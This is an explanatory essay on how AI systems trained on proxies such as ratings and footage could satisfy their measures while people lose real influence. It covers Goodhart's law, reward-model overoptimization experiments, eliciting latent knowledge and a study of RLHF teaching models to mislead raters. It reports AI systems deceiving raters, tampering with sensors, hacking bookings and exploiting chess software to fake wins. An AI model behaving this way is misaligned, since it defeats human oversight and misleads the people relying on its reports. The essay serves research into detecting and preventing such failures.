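# AI that meets its measured goals while people lose influence over outcomes

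## The scenario and the terms needed to state it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could keep meeting the goals people set for them, as judged by approval ratings, statistics and camera footage, while people permanently lose the ability to steer their society. This could happen without AI killing anyone. Paul Christiano (2019), a researcher who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and at the Alignment Research Center, made the point in a comment under his own post, *What failure looks like*. He wrote that developers could probably build AI that avoids killing people by having it "do things that are predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable". He added that those videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. By then, checking whether robots were killing people would reveal nothing, and a viewer would have to understand complicated facts beyond human comprehension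 to see the trouble.

Christiano was replying to Carl Shulman, who thought the post gave readers the false impression that armed machines would never take control. Christiano's reply concerned only the half of the post in which people's sole difficulty is specifying goals. He complained that much of the discussion about AI safety is about finding an objective that keeps machines from killing everyone. He considered that the uninteresting part of the job, and thought that people who focus on it become too optimistic about the rest.

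### Four conditions

Christiano's posts describe the failure through examples and leave it without a formal definition. Four conditions, taken together, pick it out:

1. AI systems meet the measures by which people judge them, such as ratings, statistics, reports and footage.
2. People are alive, and most of them are satisfied.
3. People no longer have real influence, which is the ability to change what happens by wanting and choosing differently, with an adequate understanding of the situation.
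4. People cannot get that influence back.

Suppose a city hands its policing and public services to AI systems and judges them by the number of complaints that residents file. After some years, complaints fall to zero. This could happen in very different cities. In one, the streets are safe, repairs happen on time, and the systems change what they do when the council asks, so nobody has lost anything. In another, the residents are dead or too frightened to complain, and any visitor would recognise the disaster at once. In a third, residents lose control of their services for ten years before they find out, cancel the contracts and regain control by hiring people who understand the sewers and patrol routes. If complaints had instead stayed high while the council was powerless to respond, the count would at least have served as a warning.

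In this failure, complaints are at zero and the residents are content. The council still meets and votes for a different kind of policing, but its votes change nothing, or change only the reports it receives. No member understands the systems well enough to find out why, and any reform would have to be carried out through the same systems that need reforming. The council still has nominal authority, meaning the formal right to decide, whether or not its decisions have any effect.

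In this definition, satisfaction means what people feel and report, whether or not their lives are good. The definition also doesn't specify how people lost their influence. One way is a takeover, in which AI systems seize control against the will of the people who held it. Disempowerment is a broader term that covers any loss of real influence by most or all people, including a gradual loss in which they willingly give up their influence bit by bit.

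### How a measure becomes a training signal

A modern AI system is a neural network, a program with very many adjustable internal values. In one common kind of training, the network produces an output, a signal scores it, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the values a little to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in 2021 that developers must therefore in the end translate whatever task they have in mind into a signal for gradient descent that indicates whether the system is doing well or poorly.

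Games supply such a signal. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes, Atari games come with a score, and a match of StarCraft II has a clear winner. Most useful work has neither, though sometimes there is something to count. Christiano's example in the interview is an AI that runs a warehouse's logistics from a distant data centre. Records of how deliveries went reach the data centre, and months later a training run uses them, labelled as a good week. A system that makes deliveries go well will get that label, and so will a system that makes the records look good by any other means. If the two produce identical records, gradient descent gives no advantage to the system that makes deliveries go well.

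When developers have nothing convenient to count, they can ask human raters to score samples of the system's output or say which of two they prefer. People are too slow to judge every output in a long training run, so the developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts. They then adjust the system until the reward model predicts high verdicts for its outputs. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Approval here means the favourable judgement of human raters, or of a model trained to predict it, used as a training signal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) described the method as the cornerstone of aligning the leading models of its day, and argued that it rewards models for *appearing* harmless and ethical.

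Christiano's remark about videos extends this recipe from text to action in the world. Shulman, in his reply, quoted an earlier description by Christiano of how such a system might work. One model learns to predict what the system will observe after a given series of actions. People look at action sequences with their predicted observations and score them, and another model learns to predict the scores. The system then searches for the actions that promise the highest score. A killing in view of a camera would score terribly, which is why Christiano expected the scheme to prevent killings. But the world enters this loop only through what the sensors pick up and what a person makes of it. Harm that no camera records, or that no rater understands, leaves the score where it was. (Shulman's own worry was that the system might tamper with the cameras, which is a further problem.)

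This can go badly even if nobody intends to deceive. Raters will sometimes approve outputs that look good but are bad. Training discourages the misrepresentations they catch and reinforces the ones they miss. The post *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes this as adverse selection, which over a long run turns accidental misrepresentation into sophisticated deception.

### Proxies

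Complaint counts, delivery records and ratings are proxies. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. *What failure looks like* lists proxies alongside the goals they stand in for: reported life satisfaction for a good life, reported crimes for actual crime, wealth on paper for effective control over resources, and a feeling of certainty for knowledge.

Large organisations could hardly run without proxies, and there is nothing wrong with using them. They become a problem when a person or an AI system finds a way to improve the proxy without advancing the goal. Christiano expects AI to make this worse because trial and error works on whatever gives quick, countable results. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work, but it has no such test for helping Bob judge whether Alice would bring about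 the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes it far easier to win Bob's vote but does much less to help him make that judgement.

### Intent alignment

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is now usually called intent alignment. It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. For example, an assistant that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is mistaken but still aligned if it believes the operator likes apples.

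A system can also be useful for years without being aligned, and this case matters more for the contented city. Christiano asked Filan to imagine an employee who cares nothing for the employer and only wants good performance reviews. The employee may do excellent work, since that is usually the easiest way to get a good review. If the employee fools the manager one week, the manager can start reviewing by the month, and later by the year. Each extension fixes the problems seen so far, but the employee still wants only good reviews. The manager cannot use this method to test for behaviour that would come to light only after the longest review period, or never.

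So meeting every measure does not alone show whether an AI system is aligned, and neither does its training objective. Christiano warns against simply equating what a system is trying to do with the objective it was trained on, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness but humans are not trying to maximise it. He also concedes that his definition of alignment is "extremely imprecise", because nobody has said exactly what "trying" means for a machine or what a person "wants".

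There are two reasons to distinguish intent alignment from real influence. First, intent alignment is defined in terms of an operator, and a system that faithfully serves a contractor or a mayor may leave the other residents with no say. Second, the scope of intent alignment is disputed. Wei Dai, another commenter on the 2019 post, suggested that AI-driven propaganda might leave everyone effectively insane. Christiano classed that as a separate problem from intent alignment, but Wei Dai thought it looked like an extreme case of machine learning delivering what people can measure. The four conditions apply whoever was right, because they describe what has happened to people without specifying the cause.

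### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Lock-in is a state in which the values or powers that steer the future can no longer be changed. A worldwide version of the contented city would be a catastrophe of the third kind, if it is an existential catastrophe at all.

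*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that the word "event" also covers slow-moving cases. It cites Ord's view that the worst effects of climate change might come long after this century, but the catastrophe would date from the time when people's actions made it almost unavoidable. A gradual loss of influence would likewise date from the day recovery became impossible. Christiano doubts that people would agree on which day that was, or notice it at the time.

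Philosophers also disagree about what such a catastrophe destroys. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, which is the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose people still have a one-in-a-million chance of taking back control of their society. Their potential is arguably intact, but the expected value of their future may have fallen almost as far as if they had no chance.

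Both definitions of existential catastrophe require a loss of value, but none of the four conditions does. A world could therefore meet all four without being an existential catastrophe, if the future the machines created were nearly as good as the one people would have created.

### Where the worry comes from and what is in dispute

Christiano set out the worry in two posts. *What failure looks like*, of March 2019, describes how proxies could gradually diverge from their goals until "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory". He said that none of the concerns in it was new. *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, of 2021, describes a society whose members are healthier and happier by every measure they have, while they lose the ability to understand the automated economy around them. Christiano warned that in this second story alignment is harder, society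 copes better, and the outcome is worse than he expected.

People disagreed from the start about whether this would happen. In 2019, Christiano himself thought it more likely than not that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Rohin Shah, replying to the post, somewhat expected the measurement problem to go away as AI systems grew more capable, because people would use them to improve their own reasoning. Tobias Baumann thought organisations had always had this problem and that AI might ease it as well as worsen it. He also argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano granted that AI need not be biased towards measurable goals, but said he was describing what was most likely to go wrong with methods of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". Baumann's objection therefore refutes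 any claim that advanced AI must fail in this way, but it has less force against a forecast about systems that still learn from a score.

It is also unclear whether such a state would last. Shulman thought the intermediate scenarios were unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano partly agreed. He expected open takeover to follow the loss of control, perhaps about a year later, and his 2021 story ends with people "either dead or totally disempowered". If that is right, the population would be satisfied only briefly before something worse happened. For the state to last, systems that no longer depended on people would need some reason to keep them alive and content. Systems that still sought the approval of living raters would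 have such a reason, as long as there was no easier way to get the same score.

How bad the outcome would be is the least settled question. *What failure looks like* says people could legitimately argue about whether the purposes pursued by AI systems were really so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Two years later, Christiano told Filan he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation. He also guessed that humanity would lose close to all of its potential in a complete failure, though this would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth. Those guesses cover every kind of alignment failure, including violent ones, so they don't include a separate figure for a world whose inhabitants are alive and pleased with it.

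## Why a rising measure can leave the goal unmet

A proxy can rise for years while progress toward the goal behind it stalls or reverses, even if nobody cheats. Christiano attributes this to some goals being easier to measure than others. It is easy to measure whether someone has been persuaded, but much harder to measure whether they have been helped to work out what is true, because checking that requires already knowing the truth. Similarly, a statement shows an owner's wealth on paper, but their effective control over resources becomes apparent only when they try to use them, and perhaps not even then. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to change the world with the proceeds, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

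Trial and error favours persuasion and paper wealth because each attempt quickly produces a result to compare with the last one, as in the campaign for Bob's vote. Someone trying to help another person find the truth gets no such signal and has to understand what new evidence implies before learning from it. If machine learning widens this gap, as Christiano expects, people might understand more than they do today and still fall behind the systems that persuade them, which would improve faster.

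### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it. They describe a regulator that acts on a metric because it has incomplete knowledge of the goal.

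In the regressional form, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so the highest scores tend to combine real merit with luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but less exceptional in skill than in height. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if goal and noise are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance, the goal still rises with the metric, but on average by only half as much.

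Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. It occurs when selection pushes the world into a range where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may track wind damage well in ordinary weather but read too low in winds above its design range.

In the causal form, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. For example, someone may use an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then build so many that the windmills change the wind.

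Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and there ended up being more cobras than before.

Of these people, only the cobra breeders were gaming a measure. A city's complaint count could likewise stop tracking the quality of its policing even if no system hides complaints. Zero complaints may be far below any count at which people have compared complaints with conditions on the streets.

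The damage from optimising a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and its goal is very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimising the measure can harm the goal if this gap has a long-tailed distribution, in which huge values are not especially rare. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

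### A measure that leaves something out

A measure can also be accurate about what it covers but omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. A human cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one attribute means less of another. The human can change the world only through a robot, and can describe only J of the L attributes to it. The robot keeps raising a proxy built from those J attributes, and its instructions don't mention the rest.

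Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system, the software that ranks posts or videos for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, the measure the system optimizes. As the system optimizes it, total utility, which counts all four attributes, rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time utility ended below its starting point.

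"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves two theorems that explain why a rising measure can leave the goal unmet. One shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute not named in the robot's objective ends at its lowest possible level. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. That would increase the robot's score, so the world would not yet have settled.

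The minimum might still be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which the outcome must be bad. It assumes that the proxy stays fixed, that the robot eventually pushes it as high as it will go, and that utility and the use of resources both increase smoothly with every attribute. It also assumes compactness, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less extra utility for the resources it uses. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy will eventually bring the human's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, this result is not guaranteed, because some incomplete proxies can rise to their maximum while utility keeps returning to an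 acceptable level.

Suppose, for example, that a society has 10 units of resources to divide between comfort, c, and influence over its own affairs, i. The true value of a division is √c + √i, so each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. The society measures only the comfort term, √c.

| Comfort | Influence | Measure (√c) | True value (√c + √i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
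| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The true value is highest when 5 units go to comfort and 5 to influence. Moving all 10 to comfort raises the measure from 2.24 to 3.16 but lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16. People lose influence without anyone opposing it, because nobody measured it and every unit spent on it could have raised the measure if spent on comfort.

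True value falls slowly at first. Moving the first unit away from the best division lowers it by about 0.02, while moving the last unit lowers it by 0.84. A society that starts at 1 and 9 also has good reason to trust its measure, because true value rises with the measure for the first four units.

In this example the loss stops at 3.16, because influence cannot fall below zero and the square root of zero is zero. The loss could be unlimited, as in the theorem, only if influence could fall lower or the true value depended on it more strongly. For example, if the true value were the sum of the logarithms of c and i, it would fall without limit as influence approached zero, however comfortable people became. The mathematics can therefore show that influence disappears, but how bad that is depends on what influence is worth.

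The example also assumes that comfort and influence compete, though often they don't. Residents who can complain and get results help a city find its broken drains, so a system that raised comfort might at first protect their influence too. The model requires the two to compete only in the end, once the easy improvements have run out and a public consultation takes up time and staff that could have gone into repairs.

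Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, making the system leave unchanged every attribute that its proxy doesn't name. If a society has comfort and influence both at 5 and 2 units to spare, the system may raise comfort to 7 but must keep influence at 5, for a true value of 4.88. Under this rule, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the system must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

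### What experiments and later theory found

Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the goal it stood for stops improving or gets worse. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were the "gold" standard, correct by definition within the experiment. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 family against these proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

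As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues tracked this against a distance, d. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a system's outputs have moved from those it gave at the start. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

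R = d(α − β log d).

In this formula, α determines the early gains and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the formula gives no gain over the starting model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the decline. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more.

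Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in the gold model's scores mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers drifted away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Their experiment treated the gold model's choices as the truth, so it left out the problem that human raters may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. It also left out deliberate manipulation of the proxy, because the systems were too weak for it, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once systems were capable of it.

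Later work extended the result to a method some developers now use, which trains systems directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Systems have also become better at exploiting flawed tests. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) point to reasoning models that were told to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

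A small error in a proxy can be enough to leave the goal unmet. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy is correct except that it rewards one intermediate state a twentieth as much as the goal. After reaching the goal, the system must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. It therefore earns the highest average score by staying in the intermediate state and never reaching the goal. The example is artificial, so it shows that small errors can have severe effects but not how often they do.

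Maier and colleagues argue more broadly that nobody can assume a trained system satisfies even its stated objective, because a finite network can't represent every possible solution, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best available setting. Any one of these limits is enough to make the system fall short of its objective. The stated objective also differs from what the developers meant, since people can't write down everything they want as a formula.

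This claim is hard to dispute but modest, since even an image classifier that mislabels one photograph fails to satisfy its objective in this sense. Maier and colleagues use the mathematics of long tails to argue that the gap can be dangerous. Optimising a proxy stays useful if the goal varies more at the extremes than the error does, and becomes harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. They argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because people leave so many of their preferences out of the objective. They concede that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Nobody can tell in advance which case applies, or at what point optimisation becomes harmful, because that would require a formula for the true goal.

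They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, for instance by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. But nobody can know how large that margin should be if they can't locate the turning point. Imperfect training might also reduce the harm by accident. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of harm applies to a robot that optimises its proxy fully, and a system that falls short might stop before the steepest part of the decline.

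*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) reports a larger version of Gao's experiment, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of comparisons used to train each proxy from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached before the decline. That score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40 per cent over this 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, but the gains clearly did not keep up with the amount of feedback.

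### When correction keeps pace

All these results concern proxies that nobody corrects. Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that people would patch them. A system told to reduce traffic jams might send drivers round in circles, because moving cars don't count as a jam. One told to reduce crime might make the form for reporting crimes longer. Hobson argued that people would quickly notice both problems. He expected a series of public failures to slow the spread of such systems, and the remaining mismatch between measures and goals to be no worse than under modern capitalism. But he assumed that people would still be able to switch the systems off and would still reason better than the systems about new situations. He also granted that after many rounds of patching, the crime system might find a method that people would not notice.

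Christiano agrees that patching will work for a while, but he expects it to fail once the whole system is too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it. Repairs would then depend on trial and error, so they too would serve some easily measured objective, perhaps over a longer period. He and Hobson differ mainly over how long people can keep patching.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy makes the requirements more exact. The human looks at the world at regular intervals and may keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, since the robot might wreck an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one. They can guarantee improvement under four conditions:

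- The robot is efficient, so it gives up an unnamed attribute only when this frees resources for a named one.
- At each review, the human names the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use.
- The world changes little between reviews compared with the time people need to react.
- The robot does not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy.

In theory, combining regular reviews with the rule against disturbing unnamed attributes even leads to the best possible state.

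The speed at which a system acts can by itself determine whether people end up better or worse off. In the society that starts with 1 unit of comfort and 9 of influence, comfort is scarcer, so measuring comfort alone is the right policy until the division reaches 5 and 5. If the system converts one unit of influence into comfort between reviews, people can stop it at that point. If it converts all nine before the first review, true value has by then dropped from 4 to 3.16, although measured comfort has risen the whole time.

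Fresh feedback is the usual form of correction in training. Developers collect new human judgements as the system changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues projected what this would achieve if k rounds divided the distance d equally. Their formula becomes

R = d(α − β log(d/k)).

If developers add rounds in proportion to the distance, d/k stays fixed. With short enough rounds, the gold score then grows for as long as optimisation continues, and correction keeps pace with it. This was a projection, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down beyond some number of rounds. The projection also requires α and β to stay constant, so the fiftieth reward model must be as reliable on the outputs it scores as the first was. That is doubtful if outputs become harder for people to judge, as Christiano expects.

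Aouad and colleagues' theory is less encouraging about how many comparisons are needed. The amount that developers can safely optimise for a proxy, measured by KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To double it, they must roughly square that number, say from a thousand to a million. But the bound applies to comparisons chosen without knowing how good the answers are. Feedback aimed at where a system has started to fail might achieve more, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

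Residents can use their influence, through protests and votes, to have parks added to the targets of a system that neglects them. But if the system neglects influence itself, each loss makes the next correction harder, until people can no longer change the proxy. With 9 units of comfort and 1 of influence, people might still use that influence to restore the balance. At 10 and 0 they could not, even if they all understood what had happened. A society could try to prevent this by adding influence to the system's targets. It would then need to measure what people can actually change, because voter turnout or the number of public consultations could rise while people's decisions had less and less effect.

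## Why good reports may not show what is happening

People can correct a faulty measure only if they notice the fault, and they learn about most of what an AI system does through reports. Developers can reward a system for a good state of the world, for a good report of that state, or for a judge's approval of the report. Suppose a city uses an AI system to repair its drains. The state of the world is whether the drains carry water away when it rains, the report is a repair log with photographs, and the approval is an inspector's signature on the log. As long as repaired drains lead to good logs, and good logs lead to signatures, it hardly matters which of the three the developers reward.

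The log will not show a broken pipe if the photograph shows only the clean grating above it. Even if the log records the broken pipe, the inspector may misread the entry or sign without reading it, so the signature does not show that the inspector knew about the damage. More cameras would reveal the pipe, but they would not make the inspector more careful.

A report can also be true and still win undeserved approval. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines a user who asks an AI system for a table at a restaurant that is already full. The system hacks the restaurant's bookings and puts the user's name on another customer's reservation. The user sees a real reservation and gives a thumbs-up, which reinforces what the system did. The user would not have approved if the screen had also shown how the system got the table.

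Developers can't avoid this problem by rewarding the actual state of the world, because the training signal still has to come from a person or system that scores its observations of the drains.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published through the Alignment Research Center, isolates the problem in a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. People can watch the room through a camera, but they leave the machinery to the system because they don't know how to operate it against a skilled thief.

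The system chooses its actions by the scheme that Shulman quoted from Christiano. A network called the predictor predicts the footage that actions would produce, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage people would rate highest. Most of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the footage.

Footage of a safe diamond can look exactly like footage of a good fake, or footage from a camera that someone has tampered with. All three get the same score, so the search treats them alike. But the predictor may hold information that is missing from the footage. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, its calculations must take account of whatever keeps the picture unchanged. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and ask how to train the system to reveal it.

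"Knowledge" here means information that the predictor uses to make its predictions, and the questions are about physical facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The argument therefore does not require deciding what the system is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying".

### Two reporters with the same answers

The obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, that uses the same internal calculations and answers questions in words. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, hoping it would also answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues find that hope plausible at first sight, but this training could produce either of two very different reporters.

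A *direct translator* answers questions by converting the predictor's internal variables into the terms people use. For example, the predictor might track what is at every position in space. The direct translator would then find the diamond's position and answer "inside the vault" or "out of the country".

A *human simulator* takes the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

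| What happens in the vault | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, in plain view | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it, in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A convincing fake replaces it | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The two reporters give different answers only on the fake, which people can't label correctly. If people leave such cases out of the training data, both reporters score equally well, so the data doesn't favour the honest one. If they include them, they will label the fake "safe" and reward the human simulator.

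Ordinary labeling mistakes also favor the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 easy cases and get 20 wrong. The direct translator agrees with 9,980 of the labels, while the human simulator reproduces the errors too and agrees with all 10,000.

One entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest for solutions, described in *ELK prize results*, uses a pair of worlds in which the camera shows the same thing, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers might reward reporters whose answers depend on more than the footage. This test could expose a reporter that relies on appearances alone. Passing would not prove that a reporter's answers are true, since an answer can depend on hidden facts and still be wrong.

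Christiano and colleagues also consider getting better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault and then label the footage, because people know what they did even when an onlooker can't tell. These labels would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that imitates the best possible onlooker. That onlooker would think of everything the operator might have planned, but would still miss whatever depends on facts neither of them knows.

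AI assistants might then teach people those facts. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants work and are honest, but argue that training a network to make predictions may still take fewer resources than any process that leaves people understanding the result. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. If so, people would know less than the predictor however much help they had, and a reporter could match the conclusions of the best-informed person alive while being wrong wherever that person was wrong. Adopting the most accurate model of the world might not help people either, because that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

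This shows that honest reporting could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails. They chose this strict standard because a method that works on systems about as capable as humans might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. They were fairly hopeful, and expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center uses the same vault example and is still looking for a way to tell whether the diamond is still there or only appears to be.

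It is harder to establish what is happening in a society than whether a diamond is in a vault, which has a clear answer. Christiano and colleagues deliberately set aside borderline questions, and suggest that honest answers to narrow questions may be enough for people to use AI safely. That may be true, but residents who wanted to know whether their council's votes still changed anything would first have to work out which narrow questions to ask. Even if a perfect direct translator answered every question truthfully, the residents might never ask the right one.

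### Would the system corrupt the camera?

Christiano suggested that developers could keep AI systems from killing people by rewarding them for acceptable videos. In a 2019 reply, Carl Shulman quoted Christiano's earlier warning that a "world which looks appealing on screen" is not the same as a good world. Reality limits what can happen far more than it limits what reaches a sensor, so a system should be able to get a high score more easily by controlling the sensor. People could look for suspicious steps in the system's plans, but Christiano had called this totally intractable once the plans became complicated. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no AI company would build a system with this weakness.

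Christiano replied that his story required only that people have access to some AI that behaved well, not that every company behave well. Even if people failed to solve intent alignment, he expected them to prevent the most overt failures, such as corrupted sensors, at least for a long time. He argued that most plausible routes to a corrupted sensor pass through intermediate stages that leave hints. A weaker AI could recognise these hints, and the system would then receive a low reward. He granted that this would eventually break down, but thought that would happen "quite late".

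He also suspected that the two of them disagreed about how likely things were to go well overall. Someone who thinks things will probably go well will expect realistic failures to be near misses, in which people have solved most of the problem and the cameras still work. Someone who expects things to go badly will picture a complete failure in which the cameras fail too.

Christiano's reply is reasonable as long as a trustworthy checker can still detect some step towards a corrupted camera. The 2021 vault example covers the later stage, when a plan may depend on facts that neither people nor their assistants understand. The two texts don't conflict, because the reply is a forecast of the most likely failures, while the vault example is about what would work in the worst case. Neither text gives a date or a level of ability at which checking stops working, and "quite late" could still come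 soon if AI progress is fast by then.

Extra sensors can delay the point at which reports stop matching what is happening, and the society in Christiano's 2021 story relies on a growing network of them. Christiano and colleagues also recommend setting up many independent sensors. But in their example of a system that guards a diamond, they call it dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from that system. Working cameras also only keep the report accurate, and a judge can approve an accurate report without understanding it.

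### An experiment on misled raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a system on approval makes people worse at judging its answers. They distinguished between whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater accepts it, and how the automatic stand-in for the rater, which is used in training, scores it. If a system exploits only the stand-in, the harm is limited because people can still reject its output, but they lose that safeguard if its answers also fool the raters.

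The experiment used two tasks and small open models of about 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set that averaged 34. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more money for correct judgements.

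For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on this task. The other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked programs.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
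|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After Wen and colleagues trained the model, raters approved of its answers more often but judged them less accurately, and the answers were hardly any more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the readers did worse than random guessing. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so the raters' errors did not come from reduced effort. After training, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. When the researchers trained the model on actual correctness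 instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

They also tried a method that looks for signs of bad output in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but on this model it did little better than guessing.

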